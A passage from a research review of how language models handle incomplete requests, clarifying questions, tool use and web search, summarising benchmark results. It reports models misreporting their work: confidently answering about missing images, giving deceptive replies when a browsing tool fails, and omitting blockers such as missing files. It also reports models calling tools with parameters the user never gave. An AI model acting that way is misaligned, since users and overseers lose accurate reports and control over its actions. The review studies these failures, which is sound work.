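| Gemma 4 31B | 32.4% | 38.6% | 50.0% | 60.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 31.7% | 40.0% | 55.7% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 35.9% | 34.5% | 50.5% | 71.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 35.2% | 40.7% | 43.5% | 82.5% |

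All five models asked or declined at nearly the same rate, but guessing raised selective risk by 18 points for Gemma 3 and by only 3 for Nemotron. The newer Gemma asked no more often than the older one, but it guessed better and hedged more of its errors.

The test conditions may have made the models less likely to ask questions. The researchers turned reasoning off for the two Gemma models and set it to the lowest level for the other three, so the results may not hold for models that reason at length before answering. Every prompt also included the instruction "Answer the following question accurately and concisely", which could easily have discouraged the models from replying with a question.

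Asking wasn't always the best response. Some shortened questions still contained strong clues, which helps explain why nearly half of the guesses were right. Another 14 of the 142 questions referred to multiple-choice options that the models never saw, so even the full versions were unanswerable. Leaving these out lowers both figures for selective risk, to 34.1% and 48.8%, but the gap remains.

The labels are a weaker point, because the 33.7% figure depends heavily on 247 corrections made to them after an AI-assisted review. The two raters had agreed on 92.5% of the replies they both scored for correctness, but this didn't reveal the mistake because they had both made it. Sadi and colleagues published the original labels with the new ones, so others can check each decision.

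Sadi and colleagues note that accuracy scoring that rewards guesses could explain why models often guess without saying so. But their experiment varied only the questions, not the incentives, so it can't confirm that explanation.

### Ambiguity that models can identify but don't ask about

"Who played Annie?" is less obviously incomplete than "Of which tribe was this chief?", but it has several answers because different actresses played Annie in 1982, 1999 and 2014. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested models on this less obvious kind of question, using 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset in which annotators had marked questions with several valid readings and written a more specific question for each reading. Of the 1,000, 575 were ambiguous, with 4.3 readings on average.

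Ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba first answered the questions and then, in a separate task, judged whether each one was ambiguous. Most models correctly identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions. But when answering, the models almost never refused and seldom asked clarifying questions. Anthropic's Claude models asked them most often, about 5% of the time.

Su and Cardie are partly right that models recognise ambiguous questions but don't show it, though the judgement task overstates this ability. Several models also labelled more than half of the clear questions ambiguous, so the label was often weak evidence of ambiguity. A model that asked for clarification whenever it applied that label would bother many users whose questions were clear. GPT-4 made the opposite error, recognising about 90% of the clear questions but only 15% to 27% of the ambiguous ones.

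A model can also recognize that a question is ambiguous but misjudge what is missing, and a clarifying question about the wrong gap would not help. When the models correctly called a question ambiguous, they attributed the ambiguity to a shared name more often than people did, and to unclear scope less often. Ben Stone, for example, is the name of several fictional characters. The scope of "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" is unclear because the user might want a continent, a front or a single battle.

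The gap between 5% here and 33.7% in the experiment by Sadi and colleagues is probably partly due to how visible the missing information was, but the two studies also used different models and prompts and counted replies differently. Sadi and colleagues grouped refusals with requests for clarification, while Su and Cardie recorded any reply that contained a clarifying question, even if it also gave an answer. Su and Cardie's categories don't separate answers that cover several readings from answers that pick one reading without mentioning the others. Covering several readings is often a good response, so a low rate of asking doesn't mean that all the remaining replies hid the ambiguity.

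### Retrieved text makes models less likely to ask

Su and Cardie reran both tasks with Wikipedia passages retrieved for each question. The passages raised average accuracy from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones. The smaller and weaker models gained 15 to 30 points, and the strongest gained 2 to 8.

Retrieval helped less with ambiguous questions because the passages could supply facts about every Annie without showing which one the user meant. With retrieval, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy gap between clear and ambiguous questions grew from 5.4 points to 16.4.

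The same passages made the models ask even less often. They also made the models more likely to judge a question clear. This helped when the question was clear, but the passages didn't help the models recognise ambiguous questions and made some worse at it. Su and Cardie suggest that models treat relevant text as a sign that a question is answerable. If the models had been comparing the passages with the question, they should have found it easier to notice several Annies, since the passages might mention more than one.

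The drop in asking was small in absolute terms because clarifying questions were rare to begin with. Part of the drop was desirable, since it was larger on clear questions, where asking for clarification wastes the user's time. Still, the direction matches Xie and colleagues' finding that search made models less likely to withhold a definite answer to underspecified questions. Looking things up can therefore fix errors caused by missing facts, but a model that misreads the question can still give a wrong answer and cite a real source for it.

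### Asking, calling a tool and declining as separate choices

A model connected to tools has more ways to respond to an incomplete request. A tool is software, such as a weather service or a database, that the model uses by writing a structured request with required parameters, such as a city and a date. If the user hasn't given the city, the model should ask for it. If the model has no weather tool, it should say that it can't help. A test that checks only whether the model called a tool would score a useful question and an invented forecast the same, because neither involves a tool call.

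*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) is a benchmark that does separate these responses. Each of its 3,652 questions comes with four written replies: a direct answer, a tool call, a follow-up question and an admission that the model can't answer. All the questions need live information, a database or some other tool, so a direct answer is always a hallucination. The correct reply is a tool call for 1,295 questions, a follow-up question for 1,062 and an admission for 1,295.

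To create the incomplete questions, the researchers chose a required parameter and had a language model rewrite the user's request without it. For the unanswerable questions, they had the model write a question closely related to the available tool but beyond what the tool could do. In one example, the tool looks up student records, but the user asks for grades. Earlier tests often paired a question with an unrelated tool, which made the mismatch easy to notice.

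Ross and colleagues tested the open models by measuring which of the four replies each model gave the highest probability, adjusted for length, instead of having it write a reply. On 258 questions the model had no tools, so choosing the tool call meant making up a tool, which is a form of tool hallucination.

| Model | Chose the correct reply | Made up a tool when it had none |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.2% | 67% |
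| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.1% | 57% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 48.9% | 23% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 49.2% | 23% |
| Nvidia 8B, ordinary tool training | 49.1% | 19% |
| Nvidia 8B, with added When2Call training | 70.0% | 1.2% |

The Llama and Qwen models, from Meta and Alibaba, did only modestly better than the 35% a model would score by always choosing the tool call. Larger models had little advantage. Most models tended not to say that they couldn't answer, and they often called a tool when they should have asked for the missing parameter. To make that call, a model has to supply the parameter itself, so it may book a table or query a database using a detail the user never gave.

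Ross and colleagues attribute this to training data that contain many examples of calling tools and few of not calling them. Their training experiment supports that explanation. They further trained an Nvidia model with 8 billion parameters, which had already learned to use tools, on pairs of correct and incorrect replies. Correct choices rose from 49.1% to 70.0%, and the model almost stopped making up tools.

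The same procedure generated the training examples and the test, so some of the gain may reflect familiarity with the test's style. But the model also improved from 36.3% to 78.1% on the part of a different benchmark where the available tools don't fit the question. Its score for making the right call when a tool did fit barely changed, from 62.2% to 62.5%. In a smaller version of the model, added caution lowered that score by about 4 points.

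The benchmark shows that a low rate of asking can reflect a model's training, and that developers can change that rate without making the model much bigger. However, these Llama and Qwen models date from 2024, and they chose between prepared replies, which is easier to score than a real conversation but less realistic. The benchmark therefore doesn't show whether a model would generate the follow-up question unprompted.

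### Missing images, broken tools and missing files

A request is most clearly incomplete when it refers to something that isn't there. OpenAI tested this by removing every chart from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts from scientific papers, and asking models the questions anyway. The right response is to say that the image is missing. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), the company's reasoning model o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT‑5.

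OpenAI had trained GPT-5 for this situation. According to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI's account of the model's safety tests, the company removed important content from users' requests during training and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't do the task. It did the same with broken tools. When a browsing tool failed, o3 replied deceptively 61% of the time and GPT-5 11%. Both tests closely resemble the training. The improvement was smaller on AbstentionBench, a broader set of questions that a model should decline, where the share declined rose from 44% to 53%.

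The improvement on missing images also didn't last. Four months later, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gave results for the next two versions, included in this table:

| Model | Missing image | Broken browsing tool |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 9% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 34% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5.2, lenient format rules | 54% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.2, strict format rules | 89% | not split by format |

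The first two rows may not be comparable with the others. For o3 and GPT-5, OpenAI counted replies it classified as deceptive, while for the later models it says it measured whether the model attempted an answer at all. A reply in which the model attempts an answer but says the image is missing could count under the second description but not the first. The increase from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 doesn't have this problem, because OpenAI reports both results in the same table.

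OpenAI says some prompts demanded a fixed format, such as "Only output an integer", which left no way to say that the image was missing, and GPT-5.2 put the format first. This explains much of the 89%, but GPT-5.2 still answered 54% of the time under lenient rules, compared with 34% for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 answered about as often under strict rules (34.3%) as under lenient ones (34.1%), so strict formats don't force a model to invent an answer. GPT-5.2 was more likely than GPT-5.1 to invent one, especially when the instructions left no room for an objection.

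GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5.1 in ordinary use. In a large sample of ChatGPT traffic, automated monitors flagged 1.6% of GPT-5.2's replies as deceptive, down from 7.7% for GPT-5.1. This category includes invented facts, false reports about tools, and overconfident answers. Requests that refer to a missing image are probably a small part of that traffic, so a model can get much worse at them and still improve overall.

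Software agents can also carry on when they should stop and ask. In some of OpenAI's coding tests, the task didn't match the code the model was given, and GPT-5.2 tended to write the whole program from scratch. OpenAI calls this arguably benign, since the model made a real attempt and didn't falsely claim success. But the user may have attached the wrong project, and a one-line question would have settled that before the model started.

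More recent models are supposed to handle such gaps better. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model, describes it as filling routine gaps from context and asking focused questions when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it can ask while continuing with work that doesn't depend on the reply. If the user doesn't respond, it makes sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits before making consequential decisions. This would avoid much of the delay caused by asking, but the announcement gives no figure for how often the model asks or how often it does so at the right moment. It lists an internal hallucination rate of 4.2%, down from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that appears to measure misleading claims about the model's own abilities.

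OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reported that in two tests, the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception". Counting false claims wouldn't detect this kind of omission. If someone asks for a summary of five files and one is missing, an accurate summary of the other four that doesn't mention the gap still leaves the reader thinking that it covers all five.

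OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions. This suggests that the models could often detect the obstacle and report it, but didn't do so reliably by default.

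## Experiments in which models ask and get an answer

Models usually do better once a user has answered their clarifying questions, though rarely as well as when the user gives every detail at the start. Models sometimes fail to ask about the missing details, or ask for things the user doesn't know. They also tend to use information less well when it arrives over several messages.

None of these experiments counted hallucinations directly. Three checked whether the final answer to a factual question was correct, which is a close proxy because a wrong answer to such a question is normally a false statement. Most of the others measured only task success, such as whether a program passed its tests. Those results show whether models can use what people tell them, but they are only indirect evidence about whether models would hallucinate less, because a broken program isn't a false statement.

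### Scoring a question by the answers it leads to

Developers often train chatbots on people's judgements of which of two replies is better. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this teaches models not to ask clarifying questions. The raters see only the next reply, so a complete answer tends to look better than a question, even if the answer assumes the wrong meaning. The researchers instead score each question by the answers it leads to.

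They start with questions that have several acceptable answers, and treat each answer as the one that a particular simulated user wanted. The model writes six candidate clarifying questions. For each candidate, a second model plays every user in turn and replies, and a third model then gives that user a final answer. The score is

score = users who got the answer they wanted / all users

A direct answer to the original question is scored the same way and is preferred in a tie. Suppose half the users who ask about "football" mean the American game and half mean soccer. A direct answer about one sport scores 0.5. Asking which sport they mean scores 1 if the model can then answer for both. If it can answer for only one, asking also scores 0.5, so the direct answer is preferred. Training then makes higher-scoring responses more likely, which should teach the model to ask only when it could use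 the user's reply.

Zhang and colleagues tested three small models on 1,960 questions. The table gives F1, a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when a model gives more of the answers users wanted and fewer other answers.

| Model's behavior | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained on ordinary preferences | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
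| Always asks, trained on later answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, trained on later answers | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Always asking raised scores by about 12 points, and four to six of those points came from the new way of scoring questions. Letting the direct model give several guesses barely changed its score, so the gain didn't come simply from having more attempts.

However, asking also helped with questions that had only one reading, where Llama 3's score rose from 31.2 to 42.9. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that clarifying questions help models find correct answers in general. But the simulated users knew the right answer and may have given hints. The researchers threw out replies that contained the answer itself, but a reply can narrow down the possible answers without containing the right one. Real people who ask a factual question usually don't know the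 answer, so models would probably lose some of this gain with them.

The models that could choose whether to ask gained much less. The Llama 2 version agreed only 53.7% of the time with human labels of which questions were ambiguous, compared with 52.1% for asking at random at the same rate. It was somewhat better at recognizing when a direct answer was enough.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to longer tasks. A simulated user continues the conversation for a few turns after each possible reply. The reply's reward combines task success in the resulting conversation with a second model's rating of the interaction, minus a penalty for length. In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. The ordinary model also removes punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't requested, and its program fails. The trained model first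 asks which splitting tool to use and how to handle errors, then writes a program that passes every test.

The average gains were modest. One version of the trained model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, solved 16.5% of a set of hard maths problems, compared with 11.0% for the original model and 12.5% for the original with a prompt encouraging it to ask questions. In a separate study, 201 people wrote documents with one of these assistants. Those who used the trained model reported 17.6% higher satisfaction and took 10.4% less time than those who used the original. Participants rated the documents and the interaction, so the study doesn't show whether the documents contained fewer factual errors.

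Training also made the model ask more needless questions. On another test, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but also on 28% of clear ones, up from 10%. Some people in the writing study complained that it asked them to repeat information they had already given.

### Asking at the right time and still answering wrongly

Later training methods are better at deciding when to ask. In *CLEAT* (2026), the trained agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and chose correctly between asking and proceeding 84% of the time, though an agent that asks when it should can still give a wrong answer.

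In *Clarification Is Not Enough*, Su and Healey (2026) used conversations about companies' financial tables to measure separately how often models ask for clarification and how often they then answer correctly. Before training, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B almost never asked for clarification on ambiguous questions. After training, Llama asked on 68% of them and Qwen on 71%, and both asked about clear questions only slightly more often than before. When they asked about an ambiguous question, Llama's final answer was right only 28% of the time and Qwen's only 18%.

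Su and Healey conclude that the main difficulty is using the user's reply, but their results don't fully separate this from asking a bad question. The simulated user gave the missing detail only if the model's question matched the expected one, and otherwise replied "irrelevant". Some of the wrong answers therefore came from models that had asked about the wrong thing. Both models are small and dated, so larger ones may do better at the calculations.

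### Coding agents with incomplete tasks

A coding agent can read the existing code and run tests, so it might recover missing details without asking anyone. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how much agents can recover this way by giving them 500 real software issues under three conditions: with the full description, with a shortened one, or with a shortened one and an instruction to question a simulated user who had the full description.

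All six models solved more of the shortened issues when they asked questions, with relative gains of up to 74%, but they solved even more when given full descriptions. When asking questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on full descriptions, while DeepSeek-V2 reached 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%.

The set-up probably made questions look more useful than they would be in practice. The shortened descriptions omitted more code and error messages than real vague reports do. The simulated user also knew which files needed changing, which was more than the original description provided. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 60% of the issues where it learned which files to change and 38% of the rest. But it learned this for only 9% of issues, so the extra information explains little of its overall gain.

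When asking was optional, the models' behavior depended heavily on the instructions. When Sonnet 4 was told only that it could ask if something was unclear, it asked nothing about 44% of the shortened issues. When it was told that asking was critical to success, that fell to 18%, and it asked about only 3% of the complete issues. The same strong instruction led Llama 3.1 70B to ask about 93% of the complete issues. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any of the instructions, so a prompt alone can't get every model to ask.

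In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model called CLARITI to ask questions on behalf of a separate coding agent. They rewarded it for questions that were specific to the issue, sought new information, could be answered from the full description, and concerned the kinds of detail that best predicted success. The coding agent then attempted 250 issues with shortened descriptions, using the answers to each model's questions.

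| Who asked | Issues solved | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but with the full description | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI made up three-quarters of the drop in success caused by the missing details. It resolved only three more issues than GPT-5, so its main advantage is that it asked 41% fewer questions. It asked about error messages and other signs of what had gone wrong in 26% of its questions, compared with 10% of GPT-5's.

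Even so, the full description contained answers to only about 37% of either model's questions. Without the reward for answerable questions, success fell to 24.4%, barely above the rate without asking. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions hurt performance by cluttering the text the agent works from. That may be true, but the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%, which seems too small to explain the 12-point drop in success by itself.

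Newer agents also ask many poor questions. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different habits. The users left out requirements most often on tasks that involved finding information. On these tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question 23.0% of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 11.8%, and no other model more than 5%. Of the 609 questions the models asked in total, 53% were about a requirement the user had already stated, and only 24% were about one the user had omitted. After asking about an omitted requirement on an information task, agents met it in only 10 of 33 cases. With the original requests, they met the same requirements 61% of the time.

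The software that connects a model to its tools also affects how often the model asks for clarification. In *AM-Bench* (2026), models asked in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs with most of these programs, but in 26.6% with NullClaw. *AM-Bench* uses results from matched tasks with full instructions to estimate how much answers would have helped. It estimates that they would mostly help agents complete tasks and would help less with obeying the user's constraints. When constraints were missing or ambiguous, compliance would rise by only 4.5 percentage points.

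### The same information over several messages

A user's reply to a clarifying question adds information partway through a conversation, and models often handle such additions badly. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, showed this by splitting 600 complete instructions across several messages. In one example, the user first asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight, then says in later messages how many snowballs he makes per hour, how many he needs and how fast they melt.

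Fifteen models received each instruction in three ways: whole, as a list of pieces in one message, and one piece per message. Performance was on average 39% lower with one piece per message than with the whole instruction. With the list, the models kept 95% of their original performance, so rewording the instruction as pieces explains little of the loss. Results were also much less consistent with one piece per message, and good and bad runs of the same instruction differed by about 50 points out of 100.

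The models often attempted a full answer too early, filled in missing facts with assumptions, and kept relying on that answer even after the user had supplied the facts. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did no better than the others. They wrote longer replies, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

This experiment doesn't directly test clarifying questions, because the simulated user supplied the next piece of the request whether or not the model asked for it. A model that asked for the missing details before answering would avoid the early guesses that caused much of the trouble. The results therefore partly support asking at the start, but they also suggest that the user's replies won't fully make up for an incomplete request.

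Losses still appear in tests that include newer models. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on the same six kinds of task with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. In about a third of 2,989 comparisons, the model given the pieces either failed a task it had solved with the whole instruction or scored at least 10 points lower out of 100. The size of the loss depended on the task and the model, and a model's performance with whole instructions didn't predict its performance with the pieces.

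Li and colleagues also tested how much the models' own earlier replies hurt their final answers. They replaced those replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had each model write its final answer again. Scores rose by an average of only 2.7 points, but the effect was uneven. In 64% of 237 conversations chosen because they had gone badly, replacing just one earlier reply improved the result. Rerunning a model can improve an answer by chance, but a check on one of the five models found a benefit beyond chance.

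Models also do worse on factual questions that arrive in pieces. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, on 750 questions that require combining several facts. Without documents to consult, the models' answer scores fell by 17% when the question was split across messages. With retrieval, they fell by 11.7% if the search used all the user's messages so far, and by 16.3% if it used only the latest one. A message such as "it was created by that person" makes a poor search query by itself. In other cases, the search found the right documents but the model failed to combine them.

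Restating the whole request can recover some of the loss. In the experiment by Laban and Hayashi, GPT-4o scored 93.0 on four kinds of task when it received the whole instruction at once and 59.1 when it received one piece per message. A final message that repeated every piece raised the lower score to 76.6. Handa and Azad found that repeating earlier messages nearly closed the gap for some retrieval methods. After asking a clarifying question, a chatbot could similarly combine the request and the reply into one complete question and answer that from scratch.

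### When people ask and when they assume

People don't ask about every ambiguity either. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, studied 100 conversations in which one person told another how to build a structure in Minecraft. The conversations contain 182 clarifying questions, but an ambiguous word such as "that" or "it" appeared near the subject of a later question only once. People asked more often about missing details of the task, such as a block's color or which way a row should point.

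When a reference was ambiguous, builders usually made an assumption, placed the blocks and sometimes asked "like that?" Occasionally the assumption was wrong, as when one builder misunderstood "the previous one" and had to redo the work. Language models tended to do the opposite, asking more about ambiguous references and less about the task. But their instructions explicitly required them to ask whenever something might be unclear, so they may not behave this way by default. The study also didn't measure whether the questions would have improved the result.

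Acting first works well in Minecraft because the other person can see a misplaced block and easily correct it. A user who receives a wrong date or an answer about the wrong person may not notice the mistake. The builders' habits are therefore a better guide for drafts and other work that is easy to check and undo than for factual answers.

### What asking costs the user

Some questions get no useful reply. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), a simulated user deflected open-ended questions and said it had no preference when its description of the task didn't include one. One trained assistant got such replies to 20% of its questions, and another, trained with a less patient user, got them to 32%. These rates come from a program following rules, and real users may also guess, misunderstand or leave.

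Questions also take time. Sonnet 4 used about 75 steps per coding task when it could ask and 65 when it couldn't, and a real user might take hours to reply. An agent can reduce the delay by continuing with work that doesn't depend on the answer, as OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra does in Codex. It can also ask fewer questions by first looking up what it can. Sonnet 4 explored the code first and asked roughly four questions per issue, while Qwen 3 Coder asked six and gained about as much information.

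A drawback of asking questions is that people then check the model's answer less carefully. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment or a smart lock, and half of them first answered two clarifying questions. Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement. For example, a recommendation might include the professional installation someone preferred but miss their one-week deadline.

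People who had answered the assistant's questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time reviewing the recommendations and more often accepted them unchanged, including the faulty ones. They were more likely to accept an error in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about than in other parts. Their general trust in the assistant didn't change, so asking people how much they trust it wouldn't have revealed the problem.

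The researchers planted the same number of errors in both conditions, so the experiment doesn't show whether asking leaves users with more errors. Users who check less could still accept fewer errors if the questions prevent enough of them. But factual errors may be especially easy to miss. In a pilot, 21 people each saw a broken requirement and a statement that contradicted its source. Six noticed the broken requirement, and only one noticed the contradiction.

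## Experiments with web search and retrieval switched on and off

Models usually make fewer factual errors when they can search the web. On short questions with easily found answers, they make few errors with search. On harder questions about law, research, medicine and programming, the best model in a February 2026 benchmark still had a hallucination rate of about 30% with search. Many of the remaining errors were claims citing real sources that didn't support them.

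### What can go wrong in a search

A model with a search tool has to decide whether to search, then write a query, choose which results to open, read them, and write an answer that cites them. A mistake at any of these steps can lead to a false answer. Suppose a doctor asks a chatbot how many days of antibiotics the current national guideline recommends for an infection.

The model may answer from memory without searching. It may have learned an older version of the guideline, and nothing in the question indicates that the guideline has changed. Models also tend to guess about obscure subjects. Fan and colleagues tested this with 350 short questions about obscure or invented things. One asked for the dimensions of a real but little-known artwork, and another asked which gallery represents an artwork that doesn't exist. The models declined to answer more often when the artwork or research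 paper was invented, and struggled more when it was real but obscure.

Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented title leaves no trace in the training data, while an obscure real one leaves just enough for a guess to have some chance of being right. The website for their HalluHard benchmark, *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard*, calls this a "dangerous middle zone" in which models fill in missing details with likely ones. A model could skip a search for the same reason, though the experiment didn't measure when models chose to search.

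If the model does search, its query may leave out important context. Suppose the doctor follows up with "And for children?" A search for those words alone won't find the guideline, which is why Handa and Azad got better results when the search used all the user's messages. Having search results also makes models less likely to ask what the user meant.

Next, the model has to choose among the results, which might include the current guideline, an older version and a news article about it. Software that retrieves passages from a fixed collection commonly converts the question and every passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. A passage can match closely without containing the answer. For example, a passage about treating adults may closely match a question about treating children.

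The model may then read too little of the source. Search engines return short extracts, and the number of days might be in a table or footnote that the extract omits. Fan and colleagues describe this weakness in SAFE, an earlier fact-checking program that relied on extracts from Google Search and so could reject true claims or accept false ones. They also report that the models they tested couldn't directly open PDFs from search results, and many research papers are available mainly as PDFs.

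Finally, the model may write something that the source doesn't contain. Fan and colleagues give the example of a claim that SimpleQA, the benchmark of short factual questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The claim cites the right paper, but according to that paper, the answers should not change over time. This is a content-grounding failure, where the cited source doesn't support the claim. In a reference failure, the source doesn't exist or the citation misidentifies it. A reader can often detect a reference failure by looking up the title, but has to read the source to detect a content-grounding failure.

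### Questions with easily found answers

With web search, GPT-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, answered 95.1% of SimpleQA's questions correctly. Fan and colleagues note that about 3% of the benchmark's own answers are probably wrong, so there is little room for improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* lists an August 2025 version of GPT-5 at 46% accuracy on SimpleQA, close to the 49% that Kalai and colleagues found, with a hallucination rate of 49%. These lower scores come from different versions or settings of GPT-5, probably tested without search, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of how much search helps.

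OpenAI made a more direct comparison by testing the same models with browsing on and off. In LongFact, models write long answers about concepts or objects such as people and places, and in FActScore they write biographies. The table shows the percentage of false claims, from OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

| Test | GPT-5-thinking, off | GPT-5-thinking, on | o3, off | o3, on |
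|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| LongFact, objects | 1.4% | 0.8% | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| FActScore | 3.7% | 1.0% | 24.2% | 5.7% |

Browsing reduced errors in all six comparisons. It helped most with biographies, where it removed about three-quarters of each model's false claims. Biographies are full of dates, jobs and places that a model can't work out from other facts, so looking them up is especially useful. But o3 with browsing still made more errors than GPT-5-thinking without it on all three tests.

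Without internet access, GPT-5 got 39% of citations wrong, according to a researcher in a *Nature* article quoted in HumanProgress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less than Previous Models Do*. GPT-4o invented or garbled about twice as many. So a model can get nearly all the facts in a biography right and still be unreliable about where facts come from.

Errors are also more common in ordinary use than on LongFact and FActScore. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* covers requests from real conversations. GPT-5-thinking got 4.5% of its claims wrong, and 4.8% of its responses contained at least one major false claim. The figures for o3 were 12.7% and 22.0%. All of these results are with browsing enabled, so they don't measure how much browsing reduced errors.

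OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reports that responses with errors were 30% less common for GPT-5.2 Thinking than for the earlier GPT-5.1 Thinking on ChatGPT queries, with search available to both and reasoning effort at its maximum. OpenAI used other models to find the errors, and these can also make mistakes.

Google's FACTS benchmark has separate tests for answering with search and answering from memory. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, an AI-generated summary of the FACTS paper, reports that search tools help but that the best models still get facts wrong about a third of the time. However, the two tests use different questions, so the difference between a model's scores doesn't measure the effect of search. A model could score higher on the search test because its questions were easier.

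### Harder questions with checked citations

Fan and colleagues created HalluHard because search had made older benchmarks too easy. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model plays the user and asks follow-up questions until the tested model has answered three times. The tested model is instructed to cite sources for its factual claims.

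Many of the questions are about specialized material. Half the research questions come from papers with 5 to 30 citations and half from papers with more than 1,000. All the papers date from 2023 or earlier, so the models could have trained on them. The programming questions cover Python, R, Scala and Elixir.

To limit costs, the researchers used 100 of the 250 questions in each of the first three fields and checked up to five claims per reply, or at most 1,500 claims per field. For each claim, a program searches for the cited source, downloads its full text where possible and selects the most relevant passages. A language model then checks whether the source exists as cited and supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination.

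The researchers compared the program's judgements with those of two people on more than 120 claims. The program agreed with the people 97.0% of the time about references and 87.9% of the time about content. The two people agreed with each other 93.5% of the time about references and 92.5% about content, so the program's content judgements are good but not as consistent as people's.

Programming replies rarely cite sources, so the researchers checked whether the code used things that don't exist, for example by installing an invented package or calling `pandas.read_jsonl`, which isn't a function in the pandas library. They counted a reply as a hallucination if it contained even one such error. They used all 200 programming questions, which gave 600 replies per model.

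They compared results with and without web search for two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-thinking.

| Field | Opus 4.5, off | Opus 4.5, on | GPT-5.2-thinking, off | GPT-5.2-thinking, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
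| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average hallucination rate for Opus and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2-thinking. (The paper's introduction puts both models at about 30% with search, but its detailed results show 38.2% for GPT-5.2-thinking.) The rate fell most for research and medicine, where both models had very high rates without search.

The rate rose slightly in two instances. GPT-5.2-thinking's increase of 2.1 percentage points on legal cases could easily be due to chance, since several claims came from each conversation and aren't independent. Another model's rate on legal cases varied between 64.6% and 69.4% when the researchers changed only its temperature, which controls how random its word choices are.

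Opus's increase on programming amounts to about 20 more faulty replies out of 600, 13 of them in Elixir, and could also be chance. The results show that search didn't help everywhere, but not that it made either model worse. Search halved GPT-5.2-thinking's rate on programming and had no measurable effect on its rate on legal cases, while roughly the opposite was true of Opus. Each model used its own company's search tool with the default settings, so the differences may come from the tools as well as the models.

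The measure counts a true statement as a hallucination if its cited source doesn't support it, and it omits statements with no citation, so a rate of 30% doesn't mean that 30% of what the model wrote was false. Under the published instructions for checking legal claims, a claim also fails if it is only partly supported or its citation has a wrong detail. Without search, a model has to cite sources from memory, so some of the improvement with search probably comes from better citations for facts the model already had right.

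These models date from late 2025, and figures for newer ones are hard to compare with theirs. A secondary listing gives GPT-6 Astra a hallucination rate of 27.2% with search, which suggests that the problem persists. But the set of questions had changed, so the figure can't show how much newer models have improved. Secondary accounts disagree about whether search helped Claude Fable 5.

### Real sources that don't support the claim

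Search reduced reference failures much more consistently than it reduced unsupported claims. The first two rows in this table show Fan and colleagues' results for research questions. The third is all hallucinated claims minus reference failures, which leaves claims that correctly identified a real source but said something it didn't support.

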